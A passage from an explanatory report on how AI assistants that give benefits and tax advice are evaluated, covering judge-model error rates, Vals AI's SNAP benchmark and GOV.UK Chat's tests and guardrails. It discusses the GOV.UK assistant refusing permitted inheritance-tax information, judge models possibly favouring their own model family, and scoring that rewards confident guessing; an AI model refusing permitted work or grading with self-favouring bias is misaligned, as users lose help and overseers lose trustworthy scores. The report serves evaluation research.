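The perfect system therefore scores 85.5%. The same assumptions give the expected score of any system, if wrong replies never happen to match a wrong reference. Let a be the share of questions that the system really answers correctly. On questions with sound references, the judge passes 90% of the correct replies and, by mistake, 10% of the wrong ones:

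Score = 0.95 × (0.90a + 0.10(1 − a)) = 0.095 + 0.76a

| True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 77.9% |
| 86% | 74.9% |
| 70% | 62.7% |
| 0% | 9.5% |

The grader's errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. Two systems with true accuracies of 90% and 86% score only 3 points apart. With 200 questions, chance could move that gap by about 8 points in either direction, if the systems' errors are unrelated. Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 1,500 questions.

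Adding more questions doesn't help if the judge treats the systems differently. Suppose two systems are both 90% accurate and the judge fails all their incorrect replies. It also wrongly fails 8% of the correct replies from one and 12% from the other, perhaps because the second writes longer replies. The systems would score 82.8% and 79.2%, and a test with a million questions would still show this gap.

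Testers can estimate the true accuracy by working backwards from the score if they have measured the judge's errors on replies that people have also graded. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimates and points out that most evaluations treat the judge's verdicts as the truth. The correction is only as accurate as the human check. If people found 10 errors in a sample of 100 verdicts, the judge's true error rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. A score of 77.9% would then mean a true accuracy between 86% and 98%.

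It takes less work to check the judge by submitting the reference answers as replies. *GPBam* (2026), a test built from German law exams, does this for each case and also submits the reference from a different case, which should score badly. This check can expose a judge that fails perfect answers or passes irrelevant ones. It can't expose a wrong reference, because a wrong reference matches itself, so somebody still has to compare the references with the source documents.

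## Public Benefits Bench: expert rubrics and simulated conversations

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is a larger test of SNAP advice than Guarino's, whose 25 published questions had at most one automatic check each. It has 459 questions and 2,931 criteria, which SNAP policy experts checked. It also lets the assistant hold a conversation with a language model playing the client. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, first published the benchmark on 9 June with funding from the Center for Civic Futures, which supports trials of new technology in public services. Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* also names the nonprofit Code for America as a partner.

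### How the test works

The questions cover all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. They range from whether someone should apply to what happens when the agency wants money back. Published scores come from a random subset of 230 questions.

Each question has an opening line and some background about the person. For example, someone asks whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana. If the assistant asks, the person can say how large the bonus was and how often the employer pays one.

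Each test uses three models. The model under test is the adviser. GPT-5.5 plays the client and answers the adviser's questions using the client's background. Claude Opus 4.7 judges whether the adviser met each criterion in the expert rubric.

A model's score is the share of all criteria it met. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 1,478 criteria for the 230 questions, or about six per question.

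In the original June version of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), now archived, the best model met 71.7% of the criteria, a score that combines accuracy with completeness. The report described this as the share of answers that were correct and said people still got incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. But a reply can meet five of six criteria and be wrong about the one that decides the case, so the score doesn't measure how often answers are correct.

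All criteria count equally, whatever the consequences of missing them. Vals AI hopes to classify questions by their stakes in future, because failing to give an office's opening hours does much less harm than misleading someone about eligibility.

### Scores with web search and conversation

Vals AI tested 12 models in four conditions. With a single reply and no web search, they met 28.2% of the criteria on average. Web search raised this to 32.7%, conversation without search to 52.7%, and both together to 58.4%.

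Newer models have been tested only with both aids. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90% and a model called Wonder Full with 73.75%. Opus 5 met 1,137 criteria, 30 more than Fable 5.1. The order of the top models is uncertain, because chance could move each score by about two points in either direction even if every criterion were independent. The real margin is larger, since a model that misunderstands one question can fail several criteria at once.

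Opus 5 also took about 30 minutes and cost about $3.95 per question. That is faster than some state helplines, where waits routinely exceed an hour, but few people would expect to wait half an hour for a chatbot. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 68.47% at about nine minutes and $0.59 per question.

### Local procedures, new rules and interacting rules

The SNAP experts found that models did badly on three kinds of question. Some depended on how a particular state or county office works, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. Others concerned recent changes, especially the restrictions on immigrants in the federal law of July 2025. The third kind required applying several rules at once, such as those for who belongs to a household, what income counts and which deductions apply.

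The October results support the third pattern best. Models met 54.8% of the criteria on income (43 questions) and 55.1% on household composition (22 questions), both below the overall average of 58.4%.

The evidence on recent changes is more limited. Models scored 51.7% on citizenship and immigration status, but the test set has only six questions on this topic. They did better on work requirements, which the same law changed, scoring 59.6% on 33 questions. Vals AI suggests that people had discussed the work requirements more widely, so newer models may have learned about them in training.

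The topic scores no longer show a clear weakness on local procedures. In June, models scored below average on questions about benefit cards and interviews, the two areas the experts used as examples. In October the scores were 60.3% and 59.9%, slightly above average, although the explanation on the page had not changed. States where counties run the programme also had nearly the same median score as other states, 57.9% against 59.9%. The experts may still be right, since these topics include many questions that don't depend on local practice. To check, someone would have to label the individual criteria that do depend on it and score them separately.

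### How reliable is the judge?

To choose a judge, Vals AI had four models grade 20 replies from GPT-5.5 and compared their verdicts with those of SNAP experts on 124 criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 100 criteria (80.6%). The other three models each agreed on 98 or 99, so the test doesn't show that Opus 4.7 is the best judge of the four.

The published results for each of the four judges add up to only 122 criteria. Because all four totals are short by two, the experts probably gave no usable verdict on two criteria. The rest divide as follows.

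| | Experts passed | Experts failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 67 | 7 | 74 |
| Judge failed | 15 | 33 | 48 |
| Total | 82 | 40 | 122 |

The judge passed 74 criteria and the experts passed 82, so the judge's score for these replies was 6.6 percentage points too low. Because the sample is small, the true bias could range from about 14 points too strict to 1 point too lenient.

The calculation of Cohen's kappa starts from the agreement expected by chance. The experts passed 67.2% of the criteria and the judge passed 60.7%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would agree this often:

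- Both pass: 0.672 × 0.607 = 0.408
- Both fail: 0.328 × 0.393 = 0.129
- Total: 0.537

They actually agreed on 100 of the 122, or 0.820. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

(0.820 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.61

The two human scorers of the 1989 tax calls reached about 0.77. The judge may still be no worse than a person, because SNAP criteria such as "explain the state's chosen option" leave more room for interpretation than the tax answer key did. To find out, two experts would have to grade the same replies independently, and Vals AI reports no such comparison.

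The previous section's calculation for a perfect system also works with this judge's error rates. It failed 15 of the 82 criteria that the experts had passed, or 18%, and passed 7 of the 40 that they had failed, also about 18%. If it makes errors at these rates throughout, a reply that meets every criterion will score about 82% on average. The expected score for any model is:

Score = 0.175 + 0.642 × true share of criteria met

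| Score from the judge | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 28.2% (average, neither aid) | 17% |
| 58.4% (average, both aids) | 64% |
| 76.93% (Claude Opus 5) | 93% |

The estimate for Opus 5 is very rough because it relies on 20 replies from a different model, and the ceiling of 82% could be anywhere from 72% to 89%. Opus 5's true share is plausibly between about 80% and 100%. The judge's errors could account for much of the shortfall in its 76.93% score, so the score alone isn't strong evidence that even the best model falls well short of what unsupervised advice requires, though Vals AI treats it as proof. Vals AI's conclusion may still be correct, since a model that meets 93% of the criteria can do serious harm by failing the rest.

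The judge may also favour models from its own family, as judges often do (see the previous section). Four of the five highest scores in October belonged to Claude models. The check against experts can't reveal this bias, because all 20 replies came from an OpenAI model. A simple test would be to regrade the top models' replies with GPT-5.5, which agreed with the experts on 99 criteria, only one fewer than Opus 4.7.

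### A Missouri question about unused benefits

Vals AI published one full conversation, in which a client in Missouri asks how long unused SNAP benefits stay on an EBT card, the payment card that holds them, after eligibility ends.

Federal rules require states to remove unused benefits permanently after nine months, or 274 days, but let each state choose when the period starts. Under the inactivity rule, the period restarts whenever the household makes a purchase or return. Under the issuance rule, each monthly deposit expires 274 days after the state issued it, even if the household uses the card every week. A Missourian with $300 left over who assumes the inactivity rule applies might buy a loaf of bread each month to preserve the balance and still lose the older deposits.

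States have chosen different rules. Montana DPHHS's *EBT Expungement* sets out the inactivity rule, under which the state counts 274 days from the last transaction. Missouri adopted the issuance rule on 14 November 2021, according to the Missouri Department of Social Services' *Expungement of Unused Benefits* (2021), a section of its staff manual.

The adviser in the published conversation had web search but did not find Missouri's rule. It explained both rules and told the client it could not confirm which one the state used. It advised spending each deposit within nine months of receiving it, which is safe under either rule.

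The adviser also gave the client two phone numbers, one for problems with the card and one for the Family Support Division, which runs SNAP in Missouri. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *EBT card* (2020), a leaflet for cardholders, confirms both numbers. After a follow-up question, the adviser explained that only the Division could answer a policy question and drafted the question to ask. That meets the standard for a good referral described in the section on Singapore.

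The judge passed the reply on three of five criteria. Vals AI's page gives the total but not which two it failed. The page also lists five points under the heading "input context", which are worded like grading criteria. If they are the criteria, the likely verdicts are as follows.

| The list calls for | The adviser's replies | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both possible rules, and which one the state chose | Explain both; state that Missouri's choice is unconfirmed | Unclear |
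| The exact period and conditions, and whether the state first takes benefits offline | Give 274 days and the conditions; explain that offline benefits can be restored on request | Pass |
| The notice period | Give 30 days | Pass |
| A warning that a large balance is at risk of theft | Mention that Missouri no longer replaces stolen benefits, without advising against a large balance for that reason | Unclear |
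| Missouri's rule: 274 days after issue, regardless of activity | State that the rule is unknown; advise planning for this one | Fail |

The total was three, so the judge probably passed the adviser on one of the two unclear points. If it failed the adviser on the first, the adviser lost two of its five marks for the same missing fact.

### Does the reply deserve the marks?

The case for failing it is that the client asked about Missouri and did not get Missouri's rule. An experienced caseworker there could have answered in one sentence. The adviser instead wrote two very long replies and left the client to contact the state, even though the client had said they couldn't call during business hours. It also said that most states use the inactivity rule, so a hurried reader might expect Missouri to use it too.

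The adviser might have found the rule with a better search. The manual section is headed "Protected", but its text has been readable online. KBIA (2024), a Missouri radio station, reported in February 2024 that another food benefit in the state expired 274 days after issue. That doesn't establish the rule for SNAP, but it would have been a reason to look further.

On the other hand, a client who follows the adviser's advice won't lose any money to expiry, because the advice is based on the stricter rule, which does apply in Missouri. The adviser also correctly calculated that a deposit made on 10 May 2026 would expire around 8 February 2027.

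Withholding the marks also rewards guessing, as scoring on accuracy alone does. If another adviser had found the same sources and simply asserted the issuance rule, it would have earned at least one more mark than the honest adviser. If it had instead asserted the inactivity rule, an error that could cost the client the balance, it would have failed the criterion on Missouri's rule, just as the honest adviser did.

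The reply should fail on Missouri's rule and get credit for safe advice. A rubric can do this with two criteria:

- The reply states that Missouri removes benefits 274 days after issue, regardless of activity.
- A person who follows the reply's advice will not lose benefits under that rule.

The published reply fails the first and passes the second, while a confident statement of the inactivity rule fails both. This still rewards finding the right answer, but also distinguishes an adviser that protects the client from one that misleads them.

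The rubric also needs a list of errors. The adviser used Louisiana as an example of a state changing its rule and said it would switch on 14 June 2026. Southeast Louisiana Legal Services gives the date as 27 June. The mistake doesn't matter to someone in Missouri, but none of the five points would catch it or a more serious false statement.

Even the criterion on notice, which the adviser apparently met, is loose. The adviser cited the 30 days' notice that federal rules require. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Expungement Notices* (2021) describes a notice sent after benefits have gone unused for 234 days, 40 days before removal. An expert who wanted Missouri's actual practice should have put the number of days in the criterion.

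### When the rule is not in public documents

The adviser was right that Missouri's public pages omit the rule. Neither the leaflet nor the Missouri Department of Social Services' *Manage My Benefit*, the state's main page for people who already receive SNAP, mentions when benefits expire. The front page of the department's *EBT Manual* lists a section on the subject but requires a password. So do several of the department's policy memos from 2019. Their pages are dated 30 January 2026, which may be when the department locked them.

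The fifth point in the list closely matches the manual's wording, so its author probably copied it from the manual or from a document based on it. That makes the rule reliable, but other people may be unable to check it and may not notice when it changes. Louisiana's switch in June 2026, for example, came only three months after the company started writing its questions.

Some other criteria in the test probably have the same problem. The SNAP experts attribute many failures to office procedures that aren't in federal manuals or on state websites. An adviser that can search only the public web has to guess at such a procedure unless it learned it in training. A low score then mainly reflects what states publish. That is useful to know, but the score is a poor measure of how well the model handles the documents it has.

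Vals AI draws a similar lesson and recommends that states publish more of their procedures or build chatbots that answer from internal manuals. A state could also publish an llms.txt file, as Maryland already does, which lists the pages that models should treat as authoritative and says when they should send people to a hotline.

The reference answer should therefore depend on the assistant's knowledge base. If a chatbot has access to Missouri's staff manual, the reference should state the definite rule, because "I could not confirm which rule Missouri uses" would be an unneeded abstention. If a general assistant is limited to public pages, the author should first check whether those pages contain the rule. If they don't, the best available reply is the one the published adviser gave, preferably cut to a tenth of its length.

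An author who still wants to test for the unpublished rule can label that criterion and report its results separately. Readers could then see how much of a model's shortfall comes from information it had no reliable way to find.

### Does the simulated client know the answer?

The adviser is supposed to learn about the client by asking questions, as a caseworker does in an interview. Vals AI describes the background given to the client model as information about the client's circumstances. But the background published for the Missouri question consists of the five points in the table above, which include Missouri's rule and nothing about the client. According to the page, the client model used these points to write its opening question and later messages.

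If that is accurate, the client had the answer key. It could steer the conversation by asking about points the adviser had missed, or give the answer away by asking whether benefits expire 274 days after issue. Its score of 99.89% for following its instructions doesn't rule this out, because the instructions themselves may contain the answer.

The conversation contains only slight signs of steering. After the first reply, the client asked whether the adviser knew for sure which rule Missouri was using, which is the subject of the fifth point. But the adviser had just stressed that it didn't know, so a real person might well have asked the same thing. The client never asked about theft, the one point on the list that the first reply had not mentioned at all. It also never revealed Missouri's rule, and its final message repeated that the state had not made its choice public.

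The client also supplied details that are not in the published background, such as two deposit dates and its working hours. GPT-5.5 may have invented them, or it may have had a second set of instructions. Or the company may have labelled the grading criteria as background by mistake when it prepared the page. One published example isn't enough to tell which of these happened, or whether other questions have the same problem. Publishing the client's complete instructions for a few dozen questions would settle both points.

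### How much does conversation help?

Conversation without web search raised the average score by 24.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for web search alone. Vals AI concludes that the ability to ask follow-up questions is far more important than web search. In the Missouri conversation, however, only the client asked questions, and the adviser replied at length.

A second reply can raise a score even if the client reveals nothing, because it gives the adviser another chance to mention required points, and a rubric of required points has no penalty for length. In the Missouri case, the remarks about stolen benefits came only in the second reply, so the adviser may have gained one mark from the conversation. Advisers with web search also searched more in conversation, about 32 times per question compared with 13 for a single reply.

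All 12 models gained similar amounts, from 18.5 to 27.4 points. If skill at interviewing were the main cause, better interviewers should have gained much more than the others. The narrow range fits better with something every model received, such as the facts the client gave, the client's prompting or the extra turns. It doesn't show which of these mattered most.

The size of the gain has also changed since June, when Vals AI reported much higher scores for single replies. The numbers of questions and criteria, the judge and the client model were the same. The table compares the averages for the same 12 models.

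| Condition | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply, no search | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Single reply, web search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no search | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Conversation, web search | 55.0% | 58.4% |

In June, conversation without search added 7.6 points, only slightly more than web search. By October that gain had more than tripled, mainly because scores for single replies had fallen by 13 points. The models made different numbers of searches in the two versions, so the company must have collected new replies, not just regraded the old ones.

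The company doesn't explain the change in either version of the page. In June, the model may have received the background together with the question, even when it could reply only once, while in October it may have had to get the background from the client. That would explain why single replies did so much worse in October. If the background included the expected answer, the June scores for single replies would also be too high. Until the company explains what it changed, neither 7.6 nor 24.5 points is a reliable estimate of how much conversation adds to the score.

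Two further tests would help separate the possible causes. In the first, the client would know only personal facts, such as income and household size, and a program would remove anything that appears in the rubric. In the second, the client would reply to every message with "Is there anything else I should know?" If the second client produced nearly the same gain as the first, most of that gain would come from giving the adviser another turn. In both tests, the judge should grade only the adviser's messages, so that the adviser doesn't get credit for a correct statement by the client.

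## GOV.UK Chat: grading a service in public use

Unlike Vals AI, which had to simulate its clients, GOV.UK Chat has thousands of real users, who ask about their own tax, benefits and visas and may act on the reply. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the official launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May, seven weeks after a quiet release to the app's users. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. The team can write reference answers for its own test questions, but not for a question a user has just typed.

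### Six criteria and three kinds of check

The Government Digital Service grades the assistant on six criteria. The last column of the table adds what a grader would need for each.

| Criterion | What it asks | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does the reply stick to the GOV.UK passages that the search found? | The retrieved passages |
| Relevance and answer rate | Does the reply address the question, and does the assistant handle out-of-scope questions correctly? | The question and the right way to handle it |
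| Factual accuracy | Do GOV.UK sources confirm every fact? | The GOV.UK pages or a reference answer |
| Factual completeness | Does the reply include every necessary detail? | A reference answer |
| Reliability | Does the assistant perform and answer consistently? | Several replies to the same question |
| Reputational safety | Does the reply avoid inappropriate or inaccurate content? | A list of content rules |

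A reply can be grounded and still inaccurate, for example if the search fetches a rule for England when the person lives in Scotland.

The team checks GOV.UK Chat in three ways. Automated tests show whether each change to the software improves the scores. Experts review conversations and replies. In 2024, content designers wrote example answers, and specialists at HMRC, the UK tax authority, scored replies for accuracy, according to Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Live monitoring flags possible problems for a person to review.

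Some automated checks need no reference answer. *Add faithfulness metric* (chaecramb, 2025) describes one that the developers added in January 2026. A judge model lists the facts in the retrieved passages, lists the claims in the reply, and compares the two. The check can catch an invented deadline but not a missing one, so checking completeness still requires a reference answer or an expert.

The faithfulness check uses an OpenAI model as the judge, and other tests can use Amazon's Nova models. Anthropic's Claude writes the replies, so these judges aren't grading replies from their own model family.

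### What a test item contains

The Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation*, the public description of the team's testing software, sets out one pattern for testing each component. A dataset contains what a user might type and the output the component should produce. The software runs the component, records the actual output and compares it with the expected one.

The expected output can be a written answer, a routing label or a safety verdict. DSIT mentions two kinds of test item, one pairing a question with an "ideal answer" and the other pairing it with the correct routing label, which indicates how the assistant should handle the question. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains that the safety check on users' questions returns pass or fail, while the check on drafted replies returns the numbers of any rules the draft breaks.

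A poor answer the assistant gave around the time of the launch shows how the components differ. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a consultancy's essay, recounts the exchange from a report in The Times. The assistant was asked whether someone earning £99,000 would still be eligible for tax-free childcare, a government contribution to childcare costs, after a £1,000 rise. It said they would, because the scheme had no upper income limit that affected them at that level.

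The scheme does have an income limit. A parent is not eligible if their expected adjusted net income, which can differ from their salary, is over £100,000. The assistant's "yes" could still have been right, because an income of exactly £100,000 is not over the limit. But one more pound of taxable income could change the answer, and the assistant did not mention this. It was at best right by luck, like the adviser in the 1989 test who never asked the father's age.

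The team keeps its real test items private, so the ones below are invented.

| Component | Input | Expected output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for attempts to trick the system | The childcare question | Pass | Is the verdict the same? |
| Router | The childcare question | "Ask for clarification" | Is the label the same? |
| Search | The childcare question | The passage with the £100,000 limit | Did the search retrieve it? |
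| Answer writer | The question and that passage | "You can qualify only if your expected adjusted net income is £100,000 or less. This may differ from your salary." | Does the reply contain these facts and nothing unsupported? |
| Check on the draft | A sound draft reply | No rules broken | Is the verdict the same? |

Testing each component separately shows the developers what to fix. They could not tell from the reply alone whether the search had missed the passage with the limit or the model had failed to use it.

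Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat* mentions a frozen copy of the search index, which the team can also use for testing. The live index changes daily as departments publish and update pages. With a frozen copy, a change in the score must come from the software or from chance, not from new content. Somebody still has to check the reference answers against the live site.

### What does 90% accurate mean?

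Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The team credits its data scientists and better language models. The team does not say whether both figures come from the same questions, so a different mix may explain part of the rise.

The figures come from a project with two public pilots.

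| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |

If the 90% is based on the 1,338 questions from the app pilot, its margin of error is less than two percentage points, so the scoring rule matters more than chance.

Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The team has separate criteria for accuracy and completeness, but its headline figure appears to combine them. An answer that covers only part of a question counts as inaccurate, even if every sentence is true. This rule is sensible for an official service, for the reasons GAO gave in its 1989 dispute with the IRS.

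The team says that inaccurate answers often cover some but not all aspects of the question, but does not say how often. If half of the inaccurate answers were true but incomplete, a softer rule that accepted incomplete answers would give a score of 95%. If eight in ten were, the score would be 98%. These scores would measure the share of answers that contain nothing false, not the share that are safe to act on. For example, the winter heating payment reply that LITRG criticised might pass under the softer rule.

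The 10% of responses outside the 90% rating can include wrong answers, such as the one about giving a house to a sister, as well as answers with omissions. Which? was too generous when it told readers the rating meant that some responses might contain omissions.

The 90% also seems to leave out questions that the assistant didn't answer. The team reports that the assistant answers 88% of in-scope questions. If unanswered questions counted as inaccurate, accuracy on the same questions could not exceed 88%. Assuming that the 90% applies only to the questions it answered, the share of in-scope questions that get an accurate answer is:

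0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79

So about one in five people with an in-scope question would not get an accurate and complete answer. Some of them may have asked about something GOV.UK doesn't cover, in which case declining was correct.

Grading errors could make the 90% figure too high or too low. The team uses both experts and automated tools to grade answers but has not published how often they agree. If the graders wrongly failed 5% of accurate answers and wrongly passed 5% of inaccurate ones, the true accuracy would be about 94%. If they never failed an accurate answer but passed 30% of inaccurate ones, it would be about 86%.

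### Grading the route as well as the text

The model that sorts incoming questions chooses from a fixed set of responses. It can return a greeting, search GOV.UK for an answer, or, when someone wants advice, say that it can't give any and suggest another way forward. The team added clarifying questions after the website pilot, in which some people got no answer because their wording was ambiguous.

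A test has to grade this choice separately from the text. The table shows how five replies to the childcare question would be graded if the test accepted either a clarifying question or a conditional answer.

| Reply | Route | Text |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. There is no income limit that affects you." | Wrong | Wrong |
| "I can't give advice." | Wrong | Nothing false, but no help |
| "What is your job title?" | Right | Useless |
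| "What do you expect your adjusted net income to be this tax year? The limit is £100,000." | Right | Right |
| "You can qualify only if your expected adjusted net income is £100,000 or less." | Right | Right |

A grader that checked only the route would pass the question about the job title, and one that checked only for false statements would pass both that question and the refusal. When the assistant asks for clarification, the test also needs a prepared user reply so the grader can check whether the assistant then answers correctly.

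DSIT lists precision and recall among the measures for components that classify questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 20 asking for advice and 80 for information that GOV.UK contains. The router labels 24 as requests for advice, 18 of them correctly. Recall is 18/20, or 0.90, because the router missed two requests for advice. Precision is 18/24, or 0.75, because it turned away six people whose questions it should have answered. An accuracy figure that covers only the answers given would leave out these six.

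The reporter from Which? may have run into this problem. She asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and the assistant replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt, the message said instead that the response did not meet the content guidelines. The assistant still refused when she asked how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes.

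The different messages suggest that two components were involved. The router probably rejected the first two attempts, while the third seems to have produced a draft that the check on replies blocked. A grader who saw only that the person got no answer would miss this difference, and fixing only the router would leave the problem with the reply check unresolved.

Whether the refusals were wrong depends on how the team distinguishes information from advice. GOV.UK explains how gifts and donations to charity affect inheritance tax, so the assistant could have summarised those rules without recommending anything, which would have been more useful than refusing. But the service promises "personalised answers" and also says it does not give advice, which leaves many cases unclear. Anyone who labels test questions needs a written definition of advice, with borderline examples.

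Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), which records the decision to check drafts, called for particular attention to false positives, or good replies wrongly blocked, because they would limit what users could do. The team has also reported that its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the assistant during the two pilots. This is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 170, and it does not measure how many harmless questions the safeguards blocked.

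### Two kinds of partial answer

When GOV.UK does not contain a complete answer, the assistant gives a partial one and directs the user to the most relevant guidance. The Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer, or no answer, to misleading information.

This policy can conflict with the accuracy rule. Suppose someone asks, "Do I get a Council Tax discount for living alone, and when will my council send the new bill?" GOV.UK explains the discount, but only the council knows when it will send the bill. The assistant's best reply is to explain the discount, say that GOV.UK does not have the date, and refer the person to the council. If the assessor requires an answer to cover every part of the question, the assistant fails for doing what its designers wanted.

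Other partial answers leave out information that GOV.UK does contain. When Which? asked about tax on rental income, the assistant gave the £1,000 allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It did not mention that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or that new digital reporting rules applied to landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. It explained the digital rules in detail when asked about them directly, so that information was in its knowledge base.

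A reference answer can separate the two cases by listing the facts that GOV.UK supports and the parts of the question that GOV.UK leaves open. The reply about Council Tax would pass because it states the discount and identifies what GOV.UK leaves open. The reply about rent would fail if the reference answer listed the choice between allowance and expenses as essential. The team has not said whether its ideal answers work this way, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the inaccurate answers were the best the assistant could give.

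The author also needs to know which documents the assistant can use. For tax questions, it draws on HMRC's guidance but not on the more detailed manuals, as ICAEW's *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) points out. If the full answer is only in a manual, the reference answer should be partial, even though an accountant could find the rest quickly.

### Trust and results since the launch

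The official name makes people trust the assistant more than they should. In early tests, some users believed its answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and others thought they would spot any mistake. The team then explained the risks in a series of opening messages. After that change, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The team has since shortened the opening messages for the app.

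Users' ratings are a poor substitute for grading. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that in the first large pilot, in 2023, nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%, but only 45 people answered that survey, so the true share who found it useful could be from about 59% to 84%. The surveys therefore show no clear improvement in satisfaction, although the team's own tests show a large improvement in accuracy. This may be partly because users also care about speed, and the assistant took 10.7 seconds on average to answer.

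The launch announcement in May gave no new accuracy figure, only a statement that the service was performing at the same level as in the recent pilot. Outside tests have been less favourable. Horton (2026) reports in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* that the tax expert Dan Neidle complained of misleading answers about childcare and capital gains tax. LITRG praised the assistant's answer on whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, but found it less accurate on tax than the official figure of 90%.

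These tests do not refute the official figure. LITRG acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax, and testers who look for weaknesses tend to choose difficult questions. But an average across all topics can be high even when results on one topic are poor. Tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, so the team should publish its accuracy for tax separately.

### What the team has not published

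The test questions, ideal answers and live monitoring code are not public. The team has not published how often its assessors agree with each other or with the judge models, how many inaccurate answers were incomplete and how many were false, or how many refusals were unnecessary. It says that the assistant scores higher on government questions than widely used AI assistants, but gives no scores for those assistants. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, cites "independent evaluation" without naming the evaluator or giving a result.

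The Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the team published most of the assistant's code but withheld its instructions to the language model, because testing had shown that these would help people trick the system. That is a good reason to keep the instructions secret, but it does not apply to an ordinary question about childcare and its ideal answer. The team could publish a small sample of questions and answers and then retire them, as GAO and the IRS did. It could also publish the error counts, which reveal no questions.
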